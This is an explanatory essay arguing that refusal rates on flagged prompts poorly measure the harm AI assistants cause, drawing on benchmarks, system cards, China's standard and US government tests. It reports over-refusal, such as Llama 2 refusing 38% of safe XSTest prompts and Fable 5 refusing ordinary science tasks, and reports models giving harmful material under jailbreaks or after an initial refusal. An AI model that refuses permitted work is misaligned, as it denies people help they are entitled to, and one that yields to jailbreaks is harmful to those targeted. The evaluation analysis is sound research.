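# Why refusal rates are a poor proxy for the harm a deployed AI assistant causes

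## What is a refusal rate, and what counts as harm?

A refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that an AI assistant declines to fulfil. In a refusal, the assistant declines all or the core of the request. In compliance, it gives users what they asked for, and in partial compliance it gives them some of it, often with warnings. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People use these assistants for advice, schoolwork, programming and conversation, and many assistants can now also browse websites, run code or send messages for the user.

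Testers usually calculate the refusal rate on flagged requests, which a company policy, an automatic classifier or a test designer has marked as ones the assistant should not fulfil. The standard example is a request for bomb-making instructions. AI companies and some governments cite a high refusal rate on such requests as a sign of safety. The refusal rate is a proxy measure, an easily measured quantity that people use in place of the one that matters, which here is harm to people.

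Developers train assistants to refuse because a model that has learned to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the concern that people may use a model to harm themselves, others or society. An early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully, so OpenAI trained later versions to refuse them.

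### How testers produce the number

A tester calculates a refusal rate by choosing prompts, collecting the assistant's responses, labeling each one as a refusal or not, and dividing the number of refusals by the total number of responses. Choosing the prompts and labeling the responses require judgment.

Most test prompts are written specifically for testing. For its safety test, described in *AILuminate* (2025), the industry consortium MLCommons contracted companies to write prompts for specific hazard categories. The mix of topics affects the score. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined ten earlier test sets and found roughly a third as many prompts about self-harm as about fraud. An assistant that always refused to help with fraud but often answered prompts about self-harm would have scored well on those sets. Their own test has ten unsafe instructions for each of 44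 topics. Other testers draw on real conversations, but selectively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a test set built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

The tester then sends each prompt to the assistant and stores the reply, which depends on which parts of the product are running. OpenAI runs many of its tests on the model alone, without the product's filters. By contrast, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, adds the model's own refusals to the blocks by the provider's software and reports the sum as total refusal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain biology and cybersecurity questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testing company Vals AI published two sets of ability scores for Fable 5, according to *Claude's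 Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. One set included Opus 4.8's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

Next, a grader labels each response. The grader may be a person, a list of keywords or another AI model, and each kind makes errors. Even a perfect grader needs a rule for mixed replies, and the rules conflict. Suppose an assistant apologises, states that it cannot help, and then gives the full answer anyway:

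- Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, would label this a partial refusal, their term for any combination of refusing and complying.
- Xie and colleagues would label it compliance, because they look only at whether the reply contains substantial content that helps with the request. A reply that opens with "Sure" and then delivers nothing useful is, for them, a refusal.
- Under the rule in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a paper on safety training, the same reply is a refusal, because it opens with a standard refusal phrase. Whatever follows the phrase does not count.

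The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which hosts metrics without endorsing them, lists a "reject rate" equal to rejected queries divided by total queries. That formula doesn't specify which queries belong in the total or how to count a request that a tester repeats. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests three times each to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Half of all the responses were harmful, but 72% of the requests drew at least one harmful response in three tries.

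### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 dangerous prompts and 200 harmless ones. The assistant refuses 170 of the dangerous prompts. Of the other 30 replies, 18 contain material that the company's content policy prohibits. The remaining 12 contain nothing prohibited. Some give general safety information, and some are too muddled to be useful. The assistant refuses 12 of the harmless prompts and answers the other 188.

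The refusal rate is 170 divided by 200, or 85%. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses, is 12 divided by 200, or 6%. Pooling the two halves would give 182 refusals in 400 prompts, or 45.5%. That figure is almost useless because it mixes refusals the designer wanted with refusals the designer did not want.

If the 200 dangerous prompts were a random sample from a larger population of dangerous requests, chance would still leave the refusal rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 90%. The prompts were commissioned rather than randomly sampled, so even that interval is a poor guide to what real users will encounter.

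Three other figures often appear with the refusal rate or in place of it. The violation rate is the share of responses that break the content policy. The safe-completion rate is the share that don't break it, whether or not they refuse. The attack success rate usually comes from a second run, in which the tester rewrites the dangerous requests as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the assistant's safeguards. If 50 of the 200 rewritten prompts produce prohibited material, the attack success rate is 25%.

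| Figure | What the tester counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals | 200 dangerous prompts | 170, or 85% |
| Over-refusal rate | Refusals | 200 harmless prompts | 12, or 6% |
| Violation rate | Responses that break the policy | 200 dangerous prompts | 18, or 9% |
| Safe-completion rate | Responses that break no rule | 200 dangerous prompts | 182, or 91% |
| Attack success rate | Harmful responses to jailbreaks | 200 jailbreak prompts | 50, or 25% |

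The violation rate and the safe-completion rate add up to 100% if the tester applies the same rules to both. The refusal rate and the violation rate add up to less than 100%, because 12 replies neither refuse nor break a rule. If the company retrained the assistant to answer 40 of the refused requests with a harmless overview, the refusal rate would fall from 85% to 65%, but the safe-completion rate would stay at 91%.

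In real tests the middle group can be very large. Lee and colleagues sent their chemistry requests to GPT-6-Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, without a jailbreak. A keyword detector classified 46.0% of the responses as refusals, and AI graders judged 2.7% to be harmful. At least half of the responses were therefore in neither category. The published totals don't show what those responses contained, but they may have been incomplete or technically wrong. A reader who saw only the refusal rate might assume that the model had helped with the other 54% of requests.

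Lee and colleagues use the term "attack success rate" for harmful answers to plain requests as well as to jailbreaks, while other testers measure the two separately. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) run the same requests with and without a jailbreak and calculate the share of non-violating responses in each condition. They subtract the share with a jailbreak from the share without one and call the difference the resilience gap. It measures how far safeguards weaken under attack, so a system with poor safeguards to begin with can have a small gap.

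### From word lists to AI graders

Researchers count refusals largely because it is convenient. In 2023 Zou and colleagues proposed an attack success rate for jailbreaks that needed only a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of these phrases. The measure spread, and some researchers inverted it. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) calls the inverted measure the refusal rate and defines it as the number of responses containing refusal keywords divided by the number of queries.

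An assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous prompts. Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest in 2023 to catch this. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, and GPT-4 fully refused 97.5%. But Llama 2 also fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

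Cui and colleagues expanded on the idea in 2024 with OR-Bench, which has 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across 25 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This suggests that models may score well on refusing toxic prompts partly by refusing more prompts of every kind. In *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, tairc rightly cautions against treating the result as a universal law, since the models have changed and software generated the prompts.

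In the XSTest trials, a simple phrase match classed GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began by saying sorry about the hamster. Röttger and colleagues relied on human labels and tried GPT-4 as an alternative grader. The following year, Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels and used some of them to compare automatic graders. They measured each grader's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 37.3 and GPT-4o scored 78.9. Several much smaller models, after training on the human labels, scored slightly above 80 and cost far less to run.

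AI graders are now common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label 3,200 responses from 16 models given the same 200 harmful prompts. The grader had matched human labels on 95 of 100 trial cases. By its labels, 17% of the responses complied fully, 4% complied partly and 77% did not comply. A safety filter blocked the other 2% before the model could reply. Counting those blocks as refusals changes the total, though only slightly here. Some tests still use word lists. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, checks the first 20 characters of a reply for refusal phrases.

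Since 2025 some developers have also changed what the grader looks for. Yuan and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse teaches it to judge how a request sounds, although the danger lies in what the answer contains. They trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe partial answer can get more than a bare refusal. Counting refusals misses much of the behaviour this training is meant to produce. OpenAI therefore uses the safe-completion rate as the main figure in its tests of challenging conversations, and keeps refusal rates for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

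### From request to outcome

Every figure so far describes a response. Downstream harm is injury, loss or distress that people later suffer partly because of what an assistant said or did.

An assistant can harm its users, for example when they follow its wrong medical advice or when it agrees with a delusion. These conversations may contain nothing that looks like a flagged request. An assistant can also harm other people through misuse, when someone uses what it provided to defraud, attack or harass them. Refusal training mostly targets this misuse, along with requests about self-harm. The assistant's own actions can cause harm too. OpenAI tests its models for unauthorised transactions and data loss during ordinary browsing and office work, where the user's request may be innocent.

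A reply can break a content policy without harming anyone. The hazards in the MLCommons test, for example, include defamation, sexual content and breach of intellectual property as well as violent crime. A reply that follows every rule can still cause harm, such as by persuading someone to stop taking their medicine.

The path from a request to harm has several links:

request → response → what the person does → outcome

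A refusal rate measures only the first arrow, and only for the requests in the test. When the assistant acts by itself, its action replaces the person's, and the harm may be done before the user reads the reply.

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how much the later links matter. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two questions seeking the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which was blunter. A refusal test would record one compliance and one refusal, whether each question came from a technician preparing a licensed display or someone building a weapon.

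A little notation makes the gap more exact. Let n(x) be the number of times people send request x to an assistant in a year. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the assistant gives response y, counting its actions as part of the response, and let h(x, y) be the average downstream harm that this response then causes. Total harm over the year is

H = Σ n(x) × p(y | x) × h(x, y),

summed over all requests and all responses. A refusal test estimates p(y | x) for one kind of response, the refusal, on a few hundred chosen requests. It contains no estimate of n(x), so a request that a million people send counts for no more than one that nobody sends. Nor does it contain an estimate of h(x, y). Anyone who reads the refusal rate as a measure of safety has to fill that in by assumption, usually by supposing that a refusal does no harm and that every other answer to a flagged request does about the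 same amount.

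## Who uses refusal statistics, and to show what?

AI companies publish refusal statistics mainly in system cards, where they help justify releasing a model. The Chinese government sets refusal rates that public AI services must meet. US agencies have published the reverse figure, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Academic researchers have scored models by how often they refuse requests in categories taken from laws. Most of these groups claim less than a reader might infer from their numbers.

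### OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 reports the safe-completion rate first. Graders check the model's actions as well as its replies. The prompts come from difficult conversations that real users had with the product. OpenAI introduced them because its models were already scoring near the maximum on an older set.

OpenAI concludes from the results that Astra did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better. This conclusion compares the two models on hard cases. OpenAI gives the same warning about average use for its tests of how the model treats users under 18 and for its mental-health tests, in which software plays a user through a long conversation and graders check every reply.

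OpenAI still uses refusal rates for jailbreaks. The published confidence intervals suggest roughly 400 prompts in each category. OpenAI tested the models without the product's filters and got these results:

| Category of jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
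| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

On OpenAI's ordinary biology test, 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses to severe requests were safe, though a quick reading of the table suggests that the model gave out dangerous biological help nine times out of ten. The main difference between the two tests is where the prompts came from. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI told other AI models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly.

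A model can also learn to resist the attacks used in its training but remain vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data. This makes it more credible that Astra resists such attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test doesn't measure how often people attack either model this way. OpenAI also cautions that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

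These qualifications are easy to omit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a public statement released two days before the card, gives the cybersecurity figures of 91.5% and 59% without explaining how the company obtained the prompts. A reader could take the 91.5% to mean that Astra stops nine in ten attempts to use it for a cyberattack, which OpenAI does not claim. OpenAI describes refusal as one layer of protection, alongside automatic classifiers, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. It bases its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" on all the layers together.

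The card's labels can also mislead. OpenAI calls one test the "Biology Model Refusal Evaluation", but on dangerous requests the score is the share of safe responses, whether or not the model refused. The test also covers dual-use requests, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones. In OpenAI's general tests, Astra improved by both handling more harmful requests safely and refusing fewer harmless ones. That pattern did not hold in biology, where its over-refusal rate on harmless questions was 2.2%, twice the 1.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol.

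SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, got quite different numbers for the same model when it ran its own test, BioTIER, on Astra with safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that this configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Astra scored lower with safeguards in BioTIER than without them in OpenAI's test, even though safeguards should raise the score. This is probably because SecureBio chose different requests and counted different things. BioTIER records a refusal when the system blocks the request, or when a panel of AI graders finds that the reply doesn't substantively answer it. A harmless general answer can therefore pass OpenAI's test without counting as a refusal in BioTIER. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that responses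 other than refusals can differ a good deal in how risky they are.

A single published refusal rate is also misleading for a model like Astra. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, and qualified security researchers can apply for a more permissive version. The same question can therefore get an answer from one account and a refusal from another.

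OpenAI has published one case in which a safety test and live use gave different results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports results from simulated conversations about self-harm. The model ChatGPT was then using followed the content policy in 96.7% of its messages, and the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. When OpenAI experimented with the new model online, however, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity.

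The simulated users may have been unlike real ones, or the live checks may have missed some bad replies. The published figures don't show which. They do show that a model can lose almost seven points on its developer's own test without the developer seeing any change in live use, and a gain of seven points might be equally hard to see.

Some of the test sets in that card also appear to be small. The scores for hateful content are 100%, 98.2% and 96.5%, which would fit as few as 57 prompts, with each failure lowering the score by almost two points. On extremism, the new model scored 90.6% and the old one 94.3%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. Ranking the two models on the raw percentages would give too much weight to a few prompts.

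### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement for the two models, reports that the safeguards that pass some questions from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 trigger in less than 5% of users' sessions on average. Anthropic set these safeguards conservatively so that it could release Fable 5 quickly, and it acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

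Outside testers triggered the same safeguards far more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It had flagged ordinary science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". All three figures can be correct. Most people rarely ask about virology or software exploits, so safeguards that stop nearly every such question will still leave most sessions unaffected. Anthropic's figure accounts for how often people send each request, n(x) in the previous section's notation, and the testers' figures do not. But a triggered safeguard has not necessarily prevented harm, and Anthropic's figure doesn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

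Fable 5 also shows why a refusal rate may describe a product better than it describes a model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the next versions, describes that pair as one model too, with classifiers added to make Fable. Fable could therefore refuse a dangerous cybersecurity question that Mythos answers, even though both use the same network.

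In its system cards, Anthropic reports tests on mental health, including suicide and self-harm, separately from its tests on prohibited requests. This makes sense because a bare refusal may be among the worst replies to someone who writes that they want to die, so a grader has to judge whether the reply was appropriate. A high score on prohibited requests therefore doesn't show that a model handles these conversations well.

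Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated tests of whether responses follow the company's safety policies, but gives only the change from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. For text, the change is +0.10%, with the remark "non-egregious". Google DeepMind concludes that the new model outperforms the old one on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low". The change doesn't show how often either model broke the policies, and the conclusion gives no number for "low". Results in this form can support the claim that the new model is about as safe as the old one by the company's own tests, but they can't support a comparison with Astra or Claude.

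The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, tests refusals because it wants to reduce abuse that might cause serious injury to people, damage to property or harm to national security. The company adds safeguards to make Grok refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm. These include requests that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and requests about self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI also tests whether jailbreaks get around the refusals.

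A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) used the same refusal test to measure the new model's willingness to help with serious crimes. It stated that xAI's mitigations "are able to curtail a majority of the risk" and that the model overall presented a low risk of malicious use and loss of control.

A test of this kind can show that a model refuses a majority of the test requests. To conclude that this covers a majority of the *risk*, one has to assume that the refused requests carry at least as much risk as the answered ones, and that the people refused don't succeed by rewording the request or going elsewhere. The card's jailbreak tests are relevant to rewording. xAI may have had other grounds for its statement, but a refusal rate on listed crimes would not establish it.

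### China's national standard

China has written refusal rates into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but companies rely on it for the safety assessment they need to register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

Under the standard, a provider prepares two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank and puts them to the service. To pass, the service must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

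The service must also pass a content test, in which at least 90% of its responses have to be acceptable. This test measures something different, because a service can refuse every question it should and still answer others with false or abusive material.

The pair of refusal limits is sensible because, as with XSTest, a service can't do well by refusing everything. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both refused more of XSTest's safe prompts than the Chinese ceiling allows. The comparison is a little unfair, since those prompts are written to sound dangerous and a Chinese provider's should-answer questions don't have to be.

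The scheme's main weakness as a measure of safety is that the provider assembles the question banks, so it has some control over how hard they are. Two companies could both report 96% even if one asked blunt questions and the other asked subtle ones. The random draw prevents a provider from picking out its best 300 results, but it doesn't prevent the provider from using an easy bank.

The choice of topics matters at least as much. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024. It listed 31 risks and required the should-refuse bank to cover 17 of them. Eight were violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion and separatism as well as terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other nine were kinds of discrimination. The should-answer bank had to include questions on China's political system, history and culture,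 presumably so that a service could not refuse every question about politics. The remaining 14 risks, including breaches of privacy and inaccurate content in specialised services such as medical ones, appeared only in the content test.

A pass shows that a service declines most of what its provider expects the authorities to want declined, without refusing everything, which is roughly what the standard requires. It doesn't show that the service refuses requests for bomb recipes or suicide methods, as a foreign reader might assume from a "95% refusal rate", or assure a Chinese user that the chatbot gives sound advice about medicines.

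### US agencies and a benchmark based on laws

The US government has mostly published compliance rates, which measure how often models respond to harmful requests instead of refusing them. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested alongside it.

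CAISI presented this as evidence that DeepSeek's models are far easier to jailbreak, and a gap of that size is hard to explain away. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models cause about twelve times as much harm, because harm also depends on how many people send such requests to each model and how much the answers help them. CAISI found in the same evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weaker than the US ones at software and hacking tasks, so an answer from R1-0528 may help a criminal less. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run R1-0528 privately, where no company can monitor its use or close an account. The 94% figure doesn't account for the weaker abilities, which may reduce harm, or the private use, which may increase it.

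The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in November 2026 that chatbots in its covert tests first refused requests and then gave material that its testers judged usable. A test that scored only the first reply would have recorded those conversations as refusals. The finding shows that the safeguards could fail this way, but not how often they fail for the public. GAO's testers also did not intend to use what they received.

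Academic researchers have tried to tie refusal more closely to the law. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024) draws 314 categories of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and tests 22 models on 5,694 prompts written to cover them. An AI grader gave each response one point for refusing, half a point for an ambiguous reply and zero for complying. A model's average score is in effect its refusal rate, and it can be broken down by category.

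AIR-Bench appeals to regulators because they can trace every topic back to a written rule and look up how a model did on it. Test designers usually choose topics by their own judgment, and Xie and colleagues found that the resulting selection can be lopsided. Zeng and colleagues offer AIR-Bench as a foundation for assessing models across jurisdictions, which is a more modest claim than saying it can certify that a model is legal.

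The difference matters because most such laws govern what companies and users do, and whether someone has broken one usually depends on the circumstances. A request to rank job applicants may be lawful for an employer that follows the required procedures and unlawful for one that doesn't, but the assistant receives the same words in both cases. A refusal earns the full point even where the law would have allowed the answer. The score is also a simple average, so a prompt about a minor breach counts as much as one about mass violence. Some laws require companies to report incidents or crisis referrals, which are real events rather than answers to test prompts.

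### Why the figure is so widely used

Testers use refusal rates in large part because they are cheap to measure. Once a tester has written the prompts, software can send them, collect the replies and grade them with hardly any human labour. Companies also release models so often that it would be hard to finish slower tests in time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists at least seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, or about one every ten days.

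Harm is much harder to count than refusals. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contributes to a serious injury. A tester who followed up 400 ordinary conversations would have a 99.6% chance of finding no injury, and would need about a million conversations to expect ten. The tester would also have to find out what the users did afterwards and whether the assistant had played a part in it. The same tester could get 400 usable data points on refusal from 400 flagged requests by the end of the day. Refusal tests are quicker because they leave out what happens between a response and its outcome.

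Percentages also appeal to journalists, customers and officials who want to rank models, but they often aren't comparable. OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores directly even between its own system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. The problem is worse across companies. Astra's 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreaks, Gemini's +0.10% and Fable's "less than 5% of sessions" are very different measures. A comparison of models' responses is sound when one tester gives every model the same prompts and grades the replies in the same way, as CAISI and Zeng and colleagues did, but it still doesn't measure the harm the models cause.

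The best argument for using refusal rates is that testers can repeat the measurement. If the prompts and the grader stay the same and the refusal rate suddenly falls, the model or its safeguards have probably changed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a fall. SecureBio received early access on 26 October, before the model's release in November 2026, and tested several versions. One ran without the separate classifiers that normally screen biological requests, so that SecureBio could see what the model would do by itself. This version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models tested under similar conditions, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often.

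SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after it got access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI disclosed a related problem in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company adjusted how readily both new models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

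In this case, a refusal rate was useful for a purpose it suits well, exposing a weak layer of protection. It did so within days, and the developer repaired the layer before release. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the same requests throughout SecureBio's assessment, so testing the finished product on those requests would have shown a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair.

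## How can an assistant refuse more and still do more harm?

Flagged requests are usually a small part of what people ask an assistant. If an assistant refuses more of them than another but handles ordinary conversations slightly worse, the extra harm in those conversations can outweigh the harm its additional refusals prevent.

To compare the two effects, sort conversations into kinds, such as requests for weapon recipes, questions about medicines and talk about a failing marriage. Total harm is then a sum over all the kinds:

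H = Σ N × q × d × s

For each kind, N is the number of conversations and q is the share in which the assistant gives a response that could contribute to harm. Such a response raises the chance of harm by d, and s is the severity of that harm. This is the earlier formula with requests grouped by kind and the average harm split into a chance and a severity.

The added chance depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a man would have found the same recipe with a search engine and used it anyway, the assistant's answer added nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the most widely accepted definition of harm as a comparison between how well off people are and how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. The paper instead uses a specified default action as the comparison, and the choice of default can change whether an answer counts as harmful. For example, mediocre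 advice about a medicine may seem harmless compared with what a bad website offers, but harmful compared with a pharmacist's advice.

Assessing severity also requires judgment. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act classified systems as high-risk partly by the severity and probability of possible harm. It also points out that adding up harm across people assumes that a harm of 1 to one person is equal to a harm of 1 to another.

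A refusal rate is evidence only about q, and only for flagged requests. It is an imperfect guide even to that, because many replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. When Lee and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna inside DrugAgent, a software harness for scientific work, its refusal rate on their chemistry requests fell from nearly 50% to 8.7%, but its share of harmful answers also fell by half. In some of their other set-ups, fewer refusals came with more harmful answers.

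The test's mix of prompts adds a further distortion. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from AIR-Bench and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts and 84.8% of the sexual ones, so it let through about seven times as large a share of the sexual prompts. Sexual requests were also over a hundred times as common in WildChat. Multiplying the two gives about 9,000 unrefused sexual requests per million queries and about 11 unrefused requests about self-harm. (The paper's printed results for sexual content and violence appear to have changed places, so these figures come from its inputs.)

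The adjusted figures still don't measure harm. An erotic story may hurt nobody, while one answer about suicide methods may contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

### An invented example

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each have 1 billion conversations a year, of which 1 million contain a flagged request. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 fulfilled flagged requests leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened, that refusals do no harm, and that every case of harm is equally severe. These numbers are invented.

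| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on flagged requests | 99% | 90% |
| Flagged requests fulfilled | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases of harm from flagged requests | 10 | 100 |
| Harm rate in unflagged conversations | 2 per million | 1 per million |
| Cases of harm from unflagged conversations | 1,998 | 999 |
| Total cases of harm | 2,008 | 1,099 |

Assistant A looks ten times as safe as B on a refusal test because it fulfils a tenth as many flagged requests, but it does nearly twice as much harm. Refusing every flagged request would prevent 10 of A's 2,008 cases of harm, while bringing its ordinary conversations up to B's standard would prevent 999.

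The result depends on treating all harms as equally severe. If a harm from a flagged request counts w times as much as one from an ordinary conversation, the two assistants do equal harm when

10w + 1,998 = 100w + 999,

which gives w = 11.1. Above that, A is the safer assistant. A weight of more than 11 is easy to defend for some requests. Bad advice might make one person ill, while help with a biological weapon might contribute to thousands of deaths. The order also reverses, with equal severity, if about 1 in 90 fulfilled flagged requests leads to harm, or if each assistant receives about 11 million flagged requests instead of 1 million.

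This is a serious defence of refusal rates, but it applies best to a few topics. Someone who cares mostly about catastrophic weapons should look at how the assistant handles requests about them. A rate averaged over defamation, sexual content and nerve agents could rise only because the assistant refuses more requests for defamation.

Severity can also be very uncertain. Yu and colleagues roughly estimated the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized chatbot platform at about $10,000, using a 0.6% failure rate from a jailbreak benchmark and estimates of the other factors from usage data and court records. But on a logarithmic scale, the court awards they used ranged from about $345 at two standard deviations below the mean to $2.9 million at two above. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate more than 8,000-fold.

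The example gives both assistants the same number of conversations, but some real products are used far more than others. When Yu and colleagues tested replies to teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimated monthly burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These figures estimate exposure and don't count injuries. The total matters to a regulator deciding which product to fix first, but a parent choosing between the products should care about harm per conversation.

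Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's objection that multiplying probabilities may be a poor fit for AI, because failures emerge from interactions between people, institutions and software. For instance, a refused user may rephrase the request or try another product, so the kinds of conversation are not separate. Yu and colleagues reply that engineers in nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty and still use such estimates, with safety margins added, to compare orders of magnitude. Their reply seems right for the example above, which only needs to show that the ranking can reverse.

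### Why testers can't easily fill in the missing part

A tester might hope to fix the problem by running ordinary prompts as well as flagged ones, but rare harms take very large samples to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test without a single harmful result should change one's mind. For rare harms and roughly independent trials, the number of trials needed to shift the odds between two possible harm rates by a factor of k is approximately

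n ≈ ln(k) ÷ (difference between the two rates).

In the invented example, A's and B's harm rates differ by 1 per million conversations. A tester would need about 690,000 conversations without any harm to halve the odds that an assistant has A's rate rather than B's, and about 2.3 million to cut those odds tenfold. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

By the same arithmetic, tests detect common failures more reliably. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 100 prompts, the chance that it gives none in 299 independent prompts is less than 5%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the calculation supports her for failures that common.

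A larger test would not help if its prompts were unlike real ones. A perfect score lets the tester put a likely upper limit on the failure rate for prompts drawn the same way, but not for real use unless the tester can show how the test prompts relate to real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble what attackers write.

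### When a higher refusal rate would mean less harm

Let F be the number of flagged requests and ρ the share that the assistant refuses in real use. Let a be the average harm after a response other than a refusal, b the average harm after a refusal, and U the harm from all other conversations. Both averages take severity into account. Then

H = F × [(1 − ρ) × a + ρ × b] + U.

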